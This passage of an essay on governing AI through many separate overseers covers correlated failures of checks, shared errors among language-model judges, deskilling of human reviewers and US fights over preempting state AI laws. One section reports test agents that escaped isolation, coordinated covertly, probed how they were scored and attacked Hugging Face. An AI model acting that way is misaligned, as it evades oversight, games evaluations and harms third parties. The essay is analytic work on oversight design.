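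The calculation changes if there can be a common-cause failure, in which one event or pressure disables several supposedly independent checks together. If this happens with probability $c$, then

$$P(\text{all fail}) = c + (1-c)\,p^n.$$

When the chance of a shared failure, $c$, is 10%, all five overseers fail in 10.03% of cases. Doubling the number of overseers only lowers this to 10.00%, but halving $c$ roughly halves it. Protecting a single overseer from the pressure helps even more. If one of the five still fails only 20% of the time when the other four are disabled, the chance that all five fail drops from about 10% to about 2%.

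Airliners can fail this way too. In 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's controls. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. A fourth hydraulic line along the same route might have been cut as well, but the crew could still use the engines because their thrust didn't depend on the hydraulics.

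For some harms, one lax centre is enough, as when a firm needs only one approval. The chance of finding a lax centre is 67% with five centres and 89% with ten. If a shared cause made the five always lax or strict together, the chance of harm would fall from 67% to 20%. Copying among centres can therefore reduce the risk of this kind of harm, although it is dangerous when a single strict centre would have been enough to stop the harm.

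AI harms differ in which of these structures fits:

| Harm | What has to go wrong | Effect of adding centres |
|---|---|---|
| A lender wrongly refuses a loan and the borrower complains | Every body that could reverse the decision fails | More overseers help if they are independent |
| No lender will lend to a creditworthy person | Every lender makes the same mistake | More lenders help if they judge differently |
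| Someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model | One developer does it and nobody stops it beforehand | More developers increase the risk |
| An AI agent breaks into another company | One developer loses control and the target's defences fail | More developers increase the risk, and better defences reduce it |

The last case combines the two structures. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance per year of losing control of an agent that then attacks someone. The chance of at least one attack is 40%. If the target's defences stop four attacks in five, the chance of a successful break-in falls to about 10%. The risk can't be judged from the number of centres alone, because some centres are possible sources of harm and others are checks on it.

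Overseers also respond to one another. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work on redundancy had taken each agency's behaviour as given, which left out competition and collective action problems among agencies. A standard game called the volunteer's dilemma, which is simpler than Ting's model, illustrates one such problem. Each of $n$ overseers can inspect a lender at cost $k$, and each gains $v$ if anybody inspects. An overseer that stays at home saves $k$ but loses $v$ if all the others stay at home too. If they all choose with the same probability, the chance that nobody inspects is

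$$\left(\frac{k}{v}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

If the burden of inspecting is a fifth of the benefit, nobody inspects in 4% of cases with two overseers, 13% with five and 17% with ten. A single overseer would always inspect, because it could not leave the job to anyone else. Overseers can avoid this by agreeing who inspects whom, as long as they share records of what each has done.

### Causes that separate checks can share

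Competition is the broadest shared cause of failure among these checks, because it can put pressure on a lender's board, its investors and the minister responsible for growth in the same year. A court is less exposed to competition, so it is valuable for the same reason as the one protected overseer in the calculation.

Checks can also fail together when they depend on the same source of money. If a lender pays its auditor, funds its regulator through fees and supports the institute that studies lending through grants, it could weaken all three by cutting its spending. Without being corrupt, they may put off a difficult investigation until their budgets recover.

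Several companies can also share an evaluator. METR has staff inside Anthropic, and OpenAI chose it for one of its pilots. METR can therefore recognise a problem at one company that it has already seen at the other. But if its tests miss a kind of dangerous behaviour, they will probably miss it at both.

Even checkers with nothing else in common may apply the same faulty standard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, points out that however many models check a program, they all judge it against a specification they did not write and cannot question. If a fair-lending rule required only that men and women be approved at the same rate, every auditor could pass a lender that turned away creditworthy applicants of both sexes.

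Checks could also fail together because they rely on the same AI model. A lender, its auditor and its regulator may buy software from three suppliers that all built it on the same model. Using three different models would help, but it is unclear how much.

### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a set of tests run by Stanford, such pairs agreed 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

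Buying models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. On Helm, when both models were wrong, pairs from the same developer chose the same answer about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy made a bigger difference, and more accurate pairs agreed more often on their errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

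They also simulated a job market, using language models' ratings of real CVs. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

If all the firms had used one model, 75% of applicants would have got no interview, so the models differed a good deal. Some of the 20% may also have been poor candidates whom independent recruiters would have rejected. Two of Kim's co-authors, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, had argued earlier that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because a similar number of people still get jobs and those with offers have more choice. This is less reassuring for lending, because a loan refused to one shopkeeper need not go to anyone else.

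The same problem affects AI systems that check other AI systems. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark, without an answer key, the answers that 39 other models gave to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models tended to be more similar to the judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

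Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond what accuracy explains. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers found this correlation in multiple-choice tests and did not establish its cause. If it holds for other tasks, AI checks will become less independent just as people find it harder to spot AI's mistakes themselves.

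A later experiment puts a number on the lost independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, such as whether one contradicts the other. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $n$ judges are worth about

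$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%. People's errors on these tasks were also correlated, but much less, and the equivalent figure for them was between 4.0 and 5.8.

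Kohli's results also suggest that a regulator could use such a panel better by having a person review every file on which the models disagree. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, whereas a majority vote over all the items got about 280 wrong. The regulator would miss far fewer errors, but people would have to read 68% of the files, which is close to the workload that led it to use AI. The share should be lower on less ambiguous tasks.

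Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as one another on legal questions, at least in one country. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the vote was wrong, a model with the right answer had usually been outvoted.

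Mixing models still helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent, and the result depended heavily on which models the researchers combined. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that using different model families doesn't consistently make errors more diverse, so the regulator couldn't rely on supplier names when choosing a model. It would have to test candidates on the same files as the lender's model, pick one that makes different mistakes, and repeat the test whenever either supplier updates its product.

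### The Hugging Face attack and a shared contractor

In the incidents of 2026, checks worked independently in one case and shared a weakness in another. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. METR later found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

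The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The first public warning therefore came from the victim, which had its own systems to protect and did not have to wait for OpenAI. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then investigated and published their findings in August. Different bodies noticed, traced and examined the attack, much as supporters of polycentric governance would hope.

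But all of this happened after the break-in. The separation between the agents should already have limited what any one of them could do, but it failed for hundreds of agents at once. The outside investigation also depended on OpenAI for access and on AI agents for much of the reading. And Hugging Face had staff who could recognise an attack, which a small clinic or town council might not have. Services Australia, for example, learned from OpenAI that an agent had been in its files.

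The incidents at Meta and Google are evidence of a common cause, since both arose in tests run by the same contractor. Hiring the same firm exposed both companies to the same mistakes, even though they compete and look like separate centres, each with its own board and safety staff.

Two incidents are too few to show that the contractor was careless. If it ran half of all such tests in the industry, two unrelated incidents would both occur in its tests a quarter of the time. A shared contractor also has the advantage that it can correct a fault for every client as soon as one of them finds it, but only if its contracts let it tell one client what went wrong at another. A regulator could require contracts to allow this, and could ask each developer which outside firms run its tests. Otherwise nobody may know that several companies depend on the same contractor until it fails.

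### How overseers come to delegate

Overseers face the same flood of work as the reviewers they oversee. A regulator that cannot hire inspectors fast enough will probably use AI sooner or later to read complaints and records.

In 2020, Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel described six "syndromes" into which polycentric governance can drift. The Ostrom Workshop's *Understanding undesirable trajectories of collective action* summarises the problems involved. Institutions can entrench gross inequalities of power, and private actors can turn public authority to their own ends. Authoritarian or technocratic government can take over. Powerful actors can hide their intentions behind administrative burdens that further complicate public programmes.

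The syndrome closest to AI delegation is what scholars of government call hollowing out, in which a public body keeps its legal powers but the staff and knowledge it needs to use them move elsewhere, often to contractors. With AI, this could happen gradually. A financial regulator might first buy a system to sort complaints, which saves time and causes no obvious harm. Officials then start to read the system's summaries instead of the files. Experienced inspectors retire, and their successors never learn to examine a loan book unaided. After some years, the regulator can still fine a lender or withdraw its licence, but it can no longer judge when to do so without the system, or check the system without asking its supplier, which may also sell to the lenders.

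The Ostrom Workshop also points to countervailing forces that "system stewards" might use to change course. But in a hollowed-out system, the stewards may themselves have lost the knowledge needed to see that something is wrong.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) explains how power can shift without any change in the law. It uses the example of imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read everything their officials sent. Tang emperors used court eunuchs as messengers to send military orders faster. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports to prioritise or delay, and so which problems the emperor treated as urgent. An AI system that ranks complaints for a regulator has a similar influence. If it ranks complaints about a new kind of discrimination last, officials may correctly handle every complaint they see and never learn about the rest.

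Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that, after adjusting for the size of each country's AI sector, fewer AI failures became public where states were more capable and more digital. He reads this as consistent with governments absorbing failures internally, where the public cannot contest them. But capable governments may also have fewer failures, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish using records of public incidents.

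Individual regulators and courts provide clearer examples. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and within weeks employees told CNN that it sometimes cited studies that did not exist. Later that year two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted that staff had used AI to help draft rulings that the judges had since withdrawn because of serious errors. As with Hugging Face, the people who caught the errors, in this case lawyers involved in the cases, had something to lose from them.

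In 2023, a Colombian judge used ChatGPT while deciding whether an insurer must pay for an autistic child's care. The Constitutional Court later let the ruling stand but called for guidelines on judges' use of AI. An appeal is supposed to offer a second, independent judgement. If the first judge had relied on one model's wrong answer, and an appeal judge asked a second model that also got the law wrong, the 87% figure suggests both judges would usually see the same wrong answer.

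### How overseeing AI wears down the overseer

A regulator could require officials to check whatever the AI produces. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this can defeat itself, because "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument starts from the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared for the rare emergencies when they have to take over. AI agents make this worse because they produce plans, explanations and actions faster than people can read them. People tire and fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. Newcomers may never acquire the skills that experienced staff are losing.

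Mitchell and her colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If a tired reviewer approves whatever is easy to read, the system can learn to produce confident, simple summaries, which make careful review even less likely. A developer can cause this unintentionally by measuring approval when it wants good judgement.

This is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from people's own accounts of losing concentration. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues measured doctors' performance more directly. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using it to spot growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The two groups of patients may have differed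 in ways the study missed, so the result does not prove that the doctors lost skill, but the drop is large enough to take that possibility seriously.

A loss of skill matters more when several overseers suffer it together. If five independent overseers each go from missing 20% of harms to missing 40%, the chance that all five miss a given harm rises from 0.03% to 1%, a 32-fold increase. This happens even though the number of overseers hasn't changed and no single event has disabled them.

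Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. People will probably adapt well where errors are common and they soon find out about them. An official who wrongly clears a lender may never find out, and so has little chance to learn.

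Some of the remedies would suit a regulator. Officials could write down their own view of a case before seeing the AI's recommendation, and handle some cases without AI to keep in practice. Managers could plant errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. The person who approves a decision should not benefit from approving it quickly. Mitchell and her colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge staff performance.

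These measures also take time, and competition makes firms reluctant to spend it. A regulator cannot lose customers to a rival, so it should find the measures easier to keep, but it still has to persuade a finance ministry to pay for work that AI appears to do for less.

### AI on the side of the weaker party

AI can also make a weak overseer much stronger. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions, of which 200 contain serious errors. If inspectors read 1,000 files chosen at random and notice 90% of the errors in them, they find about two. An AI system that scans every file and detects 60% of the errors finds 120. Even if it also flags 1% of the sound decisions, the inspectors have about 1,100 files to check, so they read roughly as many files as before and find about 60 times as many errors.

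The benefit shrinks if the lender has already used the same model. The lender will have corrected those 120 errors, and the regulator's scan will find almost none of the remaining 80. A model with completely independent errors would find 48 of those 80. A real alternative would probably find fewer, because models often share mistakes, but any number above zero may be more than human inspectors could find through random checks. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to use AI. They also have reason to choose a different model from the one used by the firms they inspect, and to listen to complaints, which can reveal errors that both models miss.

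Borrowers could use AI too. Some people hope that everyone will have a loyal personal AI representative that reads the small print, detects unfair refusals and writes appeals. In the model of members who leave an exploitative leader, the option to leave protected nobody if members never noticed what the leader was doing, and a representative could help people notice.

Jan Kulveit, known for his work on gradual disempowerment, thinks personal AI representatives would help a little but not enough. Companies and governments would have them too, and could pay for much more computing power. An individual who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers, but both sides still depend on human minds, so the individual can sometimes outwit them. That becomes much less likely if the individual has a cheap model and the company has the best one available.

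Kulveit adds that companies would find it easier than their customers to coordinate their AI systems. A company can design its systems to share information and pursue one goal, whereas the AI representatives of a million customers would have a million different goals. So even if each customer's AI were as good as each of the company's, the company could gain influence. He concludes that people would also need something like a state that aims to strengthen its citizens' power.

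The argument is plausible but largely untested. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with one another, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money. His point about computing power also applies better to some disputes than to others. If a lender recorded a shopkeeper's income wrongly, a modest AI system could find the mistake and cite the bank statement that proves it, and the lender's better model could do little about it in front of a fair judge. The more powerful model would have a bigger advantage in lobbying over lending rules, where no document settles who is right.

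Representatives may also share weaknesses. If most of them run on models from two or three companies, they will tend to overlook the same unfair clauses, and those companies may earn more from lenders than from borrowers. Effective representatives could overload regulators. If they made it free to appeal, a regulator that now receives 1,000 complaints a month might receive 50,000 and have to decide how many to let an AI system answer.

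## Shared minimum rules and central authority

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have shared irrigation water for close to a thousand years. Associations of irrigators divide the water within each canal and monitor their own members. A tribunal that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between communities. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that the tribunal complements local control by supplying the baseline rules that let the associations work. Vincent Ostrom's definition of polycentric governance also requires both general rules and independent centres.

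People who want many centres to govern AI and people who want one authority can agree that some rules must be shared, but they disagree about which ones and who should enforce them. Countries can safely differ on how a lender must word a refusal, because borrowers lose little if lenders elsewhere write worse letters. A rule needs to be shared when a centre that drops it gains at its neighbours' expense, or when a single failure would harm everyone. Human review of loans therefore needs a shared rule where lenders compete across borders. So does the security of a dangerous model's weights, because a single theft would harm everyone.

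### One world body or many

Cihon and colleagues set out six considerations for choosing between one global AI body and the present mix of separate institutions. They thought political power and efficiency favoured a single body, while slowness and the difficulty of combining wide membership with strict rules counted against it. They thought forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either arrangement. They published in 2020, so there is now almost seven years of evidence for assessing these considerations.

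Cihon and colleagues used the World Trade Organization (WTO) as their example of a powerful central institution. Environmental negotiators so feared a clash with its rules that they kept trade measures out of their own treaties. But two months before the paper appeared, the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A central AI body would probably be strong only as long as the United States and China wanted it to be. Cihon and colleagues allowed for this, suspecting that central economic institutions might merely express the power of the states behind them.

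The efficiency argument has held up better. Each forum needs its own experts and secretariat, and poorer countries and campaign groups cannot send people to all of them. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only seven belonged to all.

Experience also supports the warning about slowness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. An international panel on AI also took longer to set up with more members. Canada and France proposed one in 2018, and 15 founding members started a smaller version, the Global Partnership on AI, in 2020. The UN, with 193 members, did not appoint its own scientific panel until February 2026.

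A central rule can also disappear all at once. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. No single official could repeal the state laws on frontier AI in this way. This is only a national example, because no global AI body exists yet.

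Agreements with more members tend to be less strict, as Cihon and colleagues expected. Their example was the Paris climate agreement, which negotiators weakened so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States later left it anyway. Similarly, the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention was signed by countries outside Europe, including the United States, but it exempts national security and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies. The EU's AI Act sets much stricter requirements for companies but covers only 27 countries.

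Forum shopping has helped campaigners as well as companies. Coordination has gone better inside the United States than between countries. California's law, a failed bill in Utah and the leading bill in the House of Representatives all cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, although no central body told their drafters to use the same threshold. Trade agreements between countries also merged into the WTO without a plan, but that took decades.

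### When the centre itself fails

A company can lobby one regulator more cheaply than fifty. Cihon and colleagues cite claims that companies had undue influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, though an independent review later found no evidence that commercial interests had swayed the organization's decisions. Dividing authority among many regulators gives only partial protection, because powerful companies, unlike their critics, can afford to send people to every forum.

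In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to models that the National Security Agency selects. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) objects that the selection process is classified, and that officials showed the rules to a handful of companies but will not publish them. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a test for hacking skills could help hackers. But secrecy also leaves outsiders with no way to tell whether officials treat the president's critics and friends equally.

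An export case illustrates the problem. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026, after the story became public. This is far from proof that a company captured a regulator. But if one had, no state agency could have taken up the case, because export control is a federal matter.

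The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, tries to prevent misuse of central power. The July version, summarised in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lets a cabinet secretary restrict a frontier model when catastrophe is imminent, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer can ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. These checks guard against a secretary who acts too readily but not against one who fails to act, and the bill makes the secretary's order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds.

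### A minimum and a ceiling

The damage from a failed central authority depends heavily on whether its rules set a minimum or a ceiling. Under a minimum, every centre must meet the shared standard but can set a stricter one, which a ceiling forbids.

Suppose three states want lenders to spend 20 minutes on each file, but competition has driven their requirements down to 2. A federal minimum of 10 would raise all three. It would also help any one state return to 20, because its lenders would then spend 10 minutes more per file than their rivals instead of 18. A federal ceiling of 10 would leave all three at 2 and prevent them from requiring 20. If the federal regulator later stopped enforcing its minimum, a state could still enforce its own law, but no state could make up for a ceiling that was too low.

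States can also turn a minimum into a ceiling themselves, as some did when they forbade their environmental agencies to go beyond federal law.

The argument for ceilings is also serious. A frontier model is the same product everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for all fifty, although most of the people who bear the burden cannot vote there. Companies also complain that laws contradict each other. In the debate that Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA said that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the data they would need to do it.

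Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The case for a ceiling is also much weaker for firms that use AI than for firms that build it, because firms that use AI can change their practices from state to state without anyone having to build a second model. For example, a loan officer can spend 20 minutes on a file in Ohio and 5 in Indiana.

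### The attempt to override state AI laws

American politicians have tried to impose ceilings both with and without minimum rules. The table lists the main attempts, most of which appear in a Broadband Breakfast chronology.

| Attempt | Minimum for every state? | Ceiling on the states? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | No | Yes | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 |
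| Executive order, 11 December 2025 | No | Seeks one through lawsuits and funding | No court ruling on its legal theory |
| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | A light national standard | Yes | No statute |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Yes | Yes, for three years | Sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, 1 July 2026 | No | Yes, where state and federal rules conflict | Still a proposal |
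| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | Yes | Yes, on three kinds of duty for developers | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, outline of 19 November 2026 | Yes | No | Full text unpublished |

Because an executive order cannot repeal a state's law, this one relied on lawsuits and on withholding part of a federal broadband fund from states with "onerous" AI laws. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, the federal government's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups. A ruling on that ground could have created a ceiling on AI rules that even Congress could not lift, since the Constitution holds the federal government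 to much the same standard. Colorado rewrote its law before a court ruled on the argument.

Informal pressure may have achieved more than litigation. Utah's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a senator with 69.5% of the primary vote. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law although CCIA, a trade group, had asked him to veto it. The two states were formally equal but not equally independent, because a Republican legislature had more to lose by defying a Republican White House than a Democratic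 governor had by disappointing a trade group.

The June draft in Congress would have written the main frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and authorised $100 million a year instead of $15 million for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. It would also have required what DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) calls a form of third-party audit. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The House Democrats' AI commission came out against the draft within hours, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze on state regulation.

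The July bill kept a narrower ceiling on state rules. It barred states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but still let them regulate the firms and people who use AI. A state could therefore still have required lenders to keep human review, unless a court decided that adapting a model made a lender a developer.

In November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to this. Fiefia and Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. The new majorities are also too small to override a presidential veto.

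Even a federal law that only sets a minimum needs somebody to judge whether a state's law is stricter. A state could set a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents but define an incident so narrowly that companies reported almost nothing. Congress could avoid this problem by setting a separate minimum for each element, so that a state could shorten the deadline or widen the definition but could not weaken one in exchange for strengthening the other.

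### Four ways to change what a firm gains

A common rule protects oversight only if it reduces what a firm gains by dropping oversight. In the two-lender game, the first lender to drop review gained 1 per loan and the second gained 1.5, before losses from errors. Four designs are meant to reduce that gain.

| Design | Effect on the gain from dropping oversight | Who could defect | Who would notice |
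|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of market access | Puts the firm's sales in that market at risk | A firm that fakes its reviews, or a government that exempts a favoured supplier | Inspectors with access to records, and rivals that still pay reviewers |
| Liability | Returns part of the harm to the firm | A firm that keeps no records or owns too little to pay | People harmed, if they learn how the firm decided |
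| Licensed private verifiers | None, unless the firm needs the certificate | A verifier that wants to keep its client | A second verifier who repeats the test |
| International agreement with inspection | Takes away the advantage of rivals abroad | A state that runs a secret project or stops enforcing | Inspectors at large sites, and employees elsewhere |

The threat of losing market access can preserve a standard that firms still meet but can fail to restore one they have abandoned. Suppose dropping human review costs a lender 0.5 per loan in errors, and a country catches one offender in ten each year and bans it for four years. If its rivals still review loans, a lender gains 0.5 per loan by dropping review but risks losing 3 per loan for four years. The expected loss of 1.2 exceeds the gain, so the lender keeps its reviewers. If its rivals have already dropped review, the lender earns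 nothing by keeping its reviewers and 1 per loan by dismissing them. A ban then puts only 1 per loan at risk for four years, an expected loss of 0.4, so the lender dismisses them.

Governments may also hesitate to carry out the threat. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but that decision is hard once hospitals and tax offices depend on the model.

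Liability makes errors more expensive for the firm. In the earlier example, a lender never gained by dropping review once it bore more than 30% of the cost of its errors. If only one victim in ten wins in court, damages must exceed three times the harm to have the same effect.

Current proposals would do little for a refused borrower. The European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but compensate people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refused loan. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from US Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, describes a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The borrower is not obviously a user of the lender's system, nor is a company attacked by an escaped agent obviously a user of that agent.

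Licensed verifiers change a firm's incentives only when the certificate is worth having, for example because the firm cannot sell without it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body, to which developers would submit models for testing before release. Models would eventually have to pass before they could be deployed in the United States. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds to police brokers.

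Stanger compares the idea to Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company backed with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. The comparison is only partly fair, because Facebook's board had no public authority behind it. A broker that deals with the public must generally belong to FINRA, and a federal agency approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI standards body would need a similar agency above it. The audits in Gujarat suggest it would probably also need a rule against developers choosing their own testers. Schruers raises the more basic difficulty that lawmakers have not yet defined what an AI audit should measure.

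### Inspection between states

An international agreement can make restraint easier for each country because its rivals have promised the same. But the promise does little unless each country can check that the others are keeping it, which has sometimes required ingenuity in arms control. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

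*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this case with AI. Trained experts could check a neutron reading against an objective standard, but no accepted measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Private companies lead AI development, and a model may be out of date before diplomats finish negotiating about it.

Inspectors could still measure the inputs to AI training. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips that few companies can supply. A treaty could therefore limit the computing power used in a training run more easily than it could guarantee that a person spends 20 minutes on each loan. A state could cheat by spreading its training over many small sites. Its own engineers might be the only people to notice, so the treaty would need to protect engineers who reported it.

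So far the United States and China have agreed only to talk and to warn each other. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither arrangement lets anyone inspect a data centre. Arms control specialists call such steps confidence-building measures, meaning that they reduce risk through openness without limiting what either side may build. They can help because a government that hears quickly about an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

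The UN process includes far more countries and imposes even fewer obligations on them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both confined to non-military uses. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and the dialogue cannot make binding decisions. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council in September. The Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto them.

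### A federal order for AI

*The Digital Gorilla* proposes dividing authority over AI between central and local institutions. It treats powerful AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and companies, and borrows James Madison's idea that each holder of power should limit the others. Central bodies could demand documents from companies and would bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing and asylum claims. Companies that use AI would have a legal duty to act in the interest of the people it affects. Communities could refuse a system after assessing its impact, and permission for AI to make decisions would expire unless renewed.

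Expiry dates may be the most useful part for human oversight, because they shift the burden of proof from regulators to firms. A regulator worried about lending decisions made without human review must normally gather evidence and overcome opposition from the lenders that profit from the practice. If permission lapsed after two years, the lenders would have to show that the practice had worked in order to renew it. The law would also have to make them keep some reviewers in the meantime, or they could argue that returning to human review was impossible.

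The proposal lists mandatory human override among its local mechanisms. This seems a mistake where firms compete across borders, because a community that waived the requirement could draw business from one that kept it. Human override in high-stakes decisions would fit better among the shared minimum rules, which local bodies could add to.

Government would also centralise temporarily when AI advanced fast enough to threaten the whole system, and return power to lower levels when the rules became too rigid. The paper suggests triggers such as market concentration but sets no thresholds. It recommends that emergency powers expire automatically but leaves open who would decide that the emergency was over. It also warns of "governance theater", in which committees multiply while decisions stall. Its analysis covers only liberal democracies with market economies, so it offers no answer to competition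 with China.

### Who can check the firms that build frontier AI

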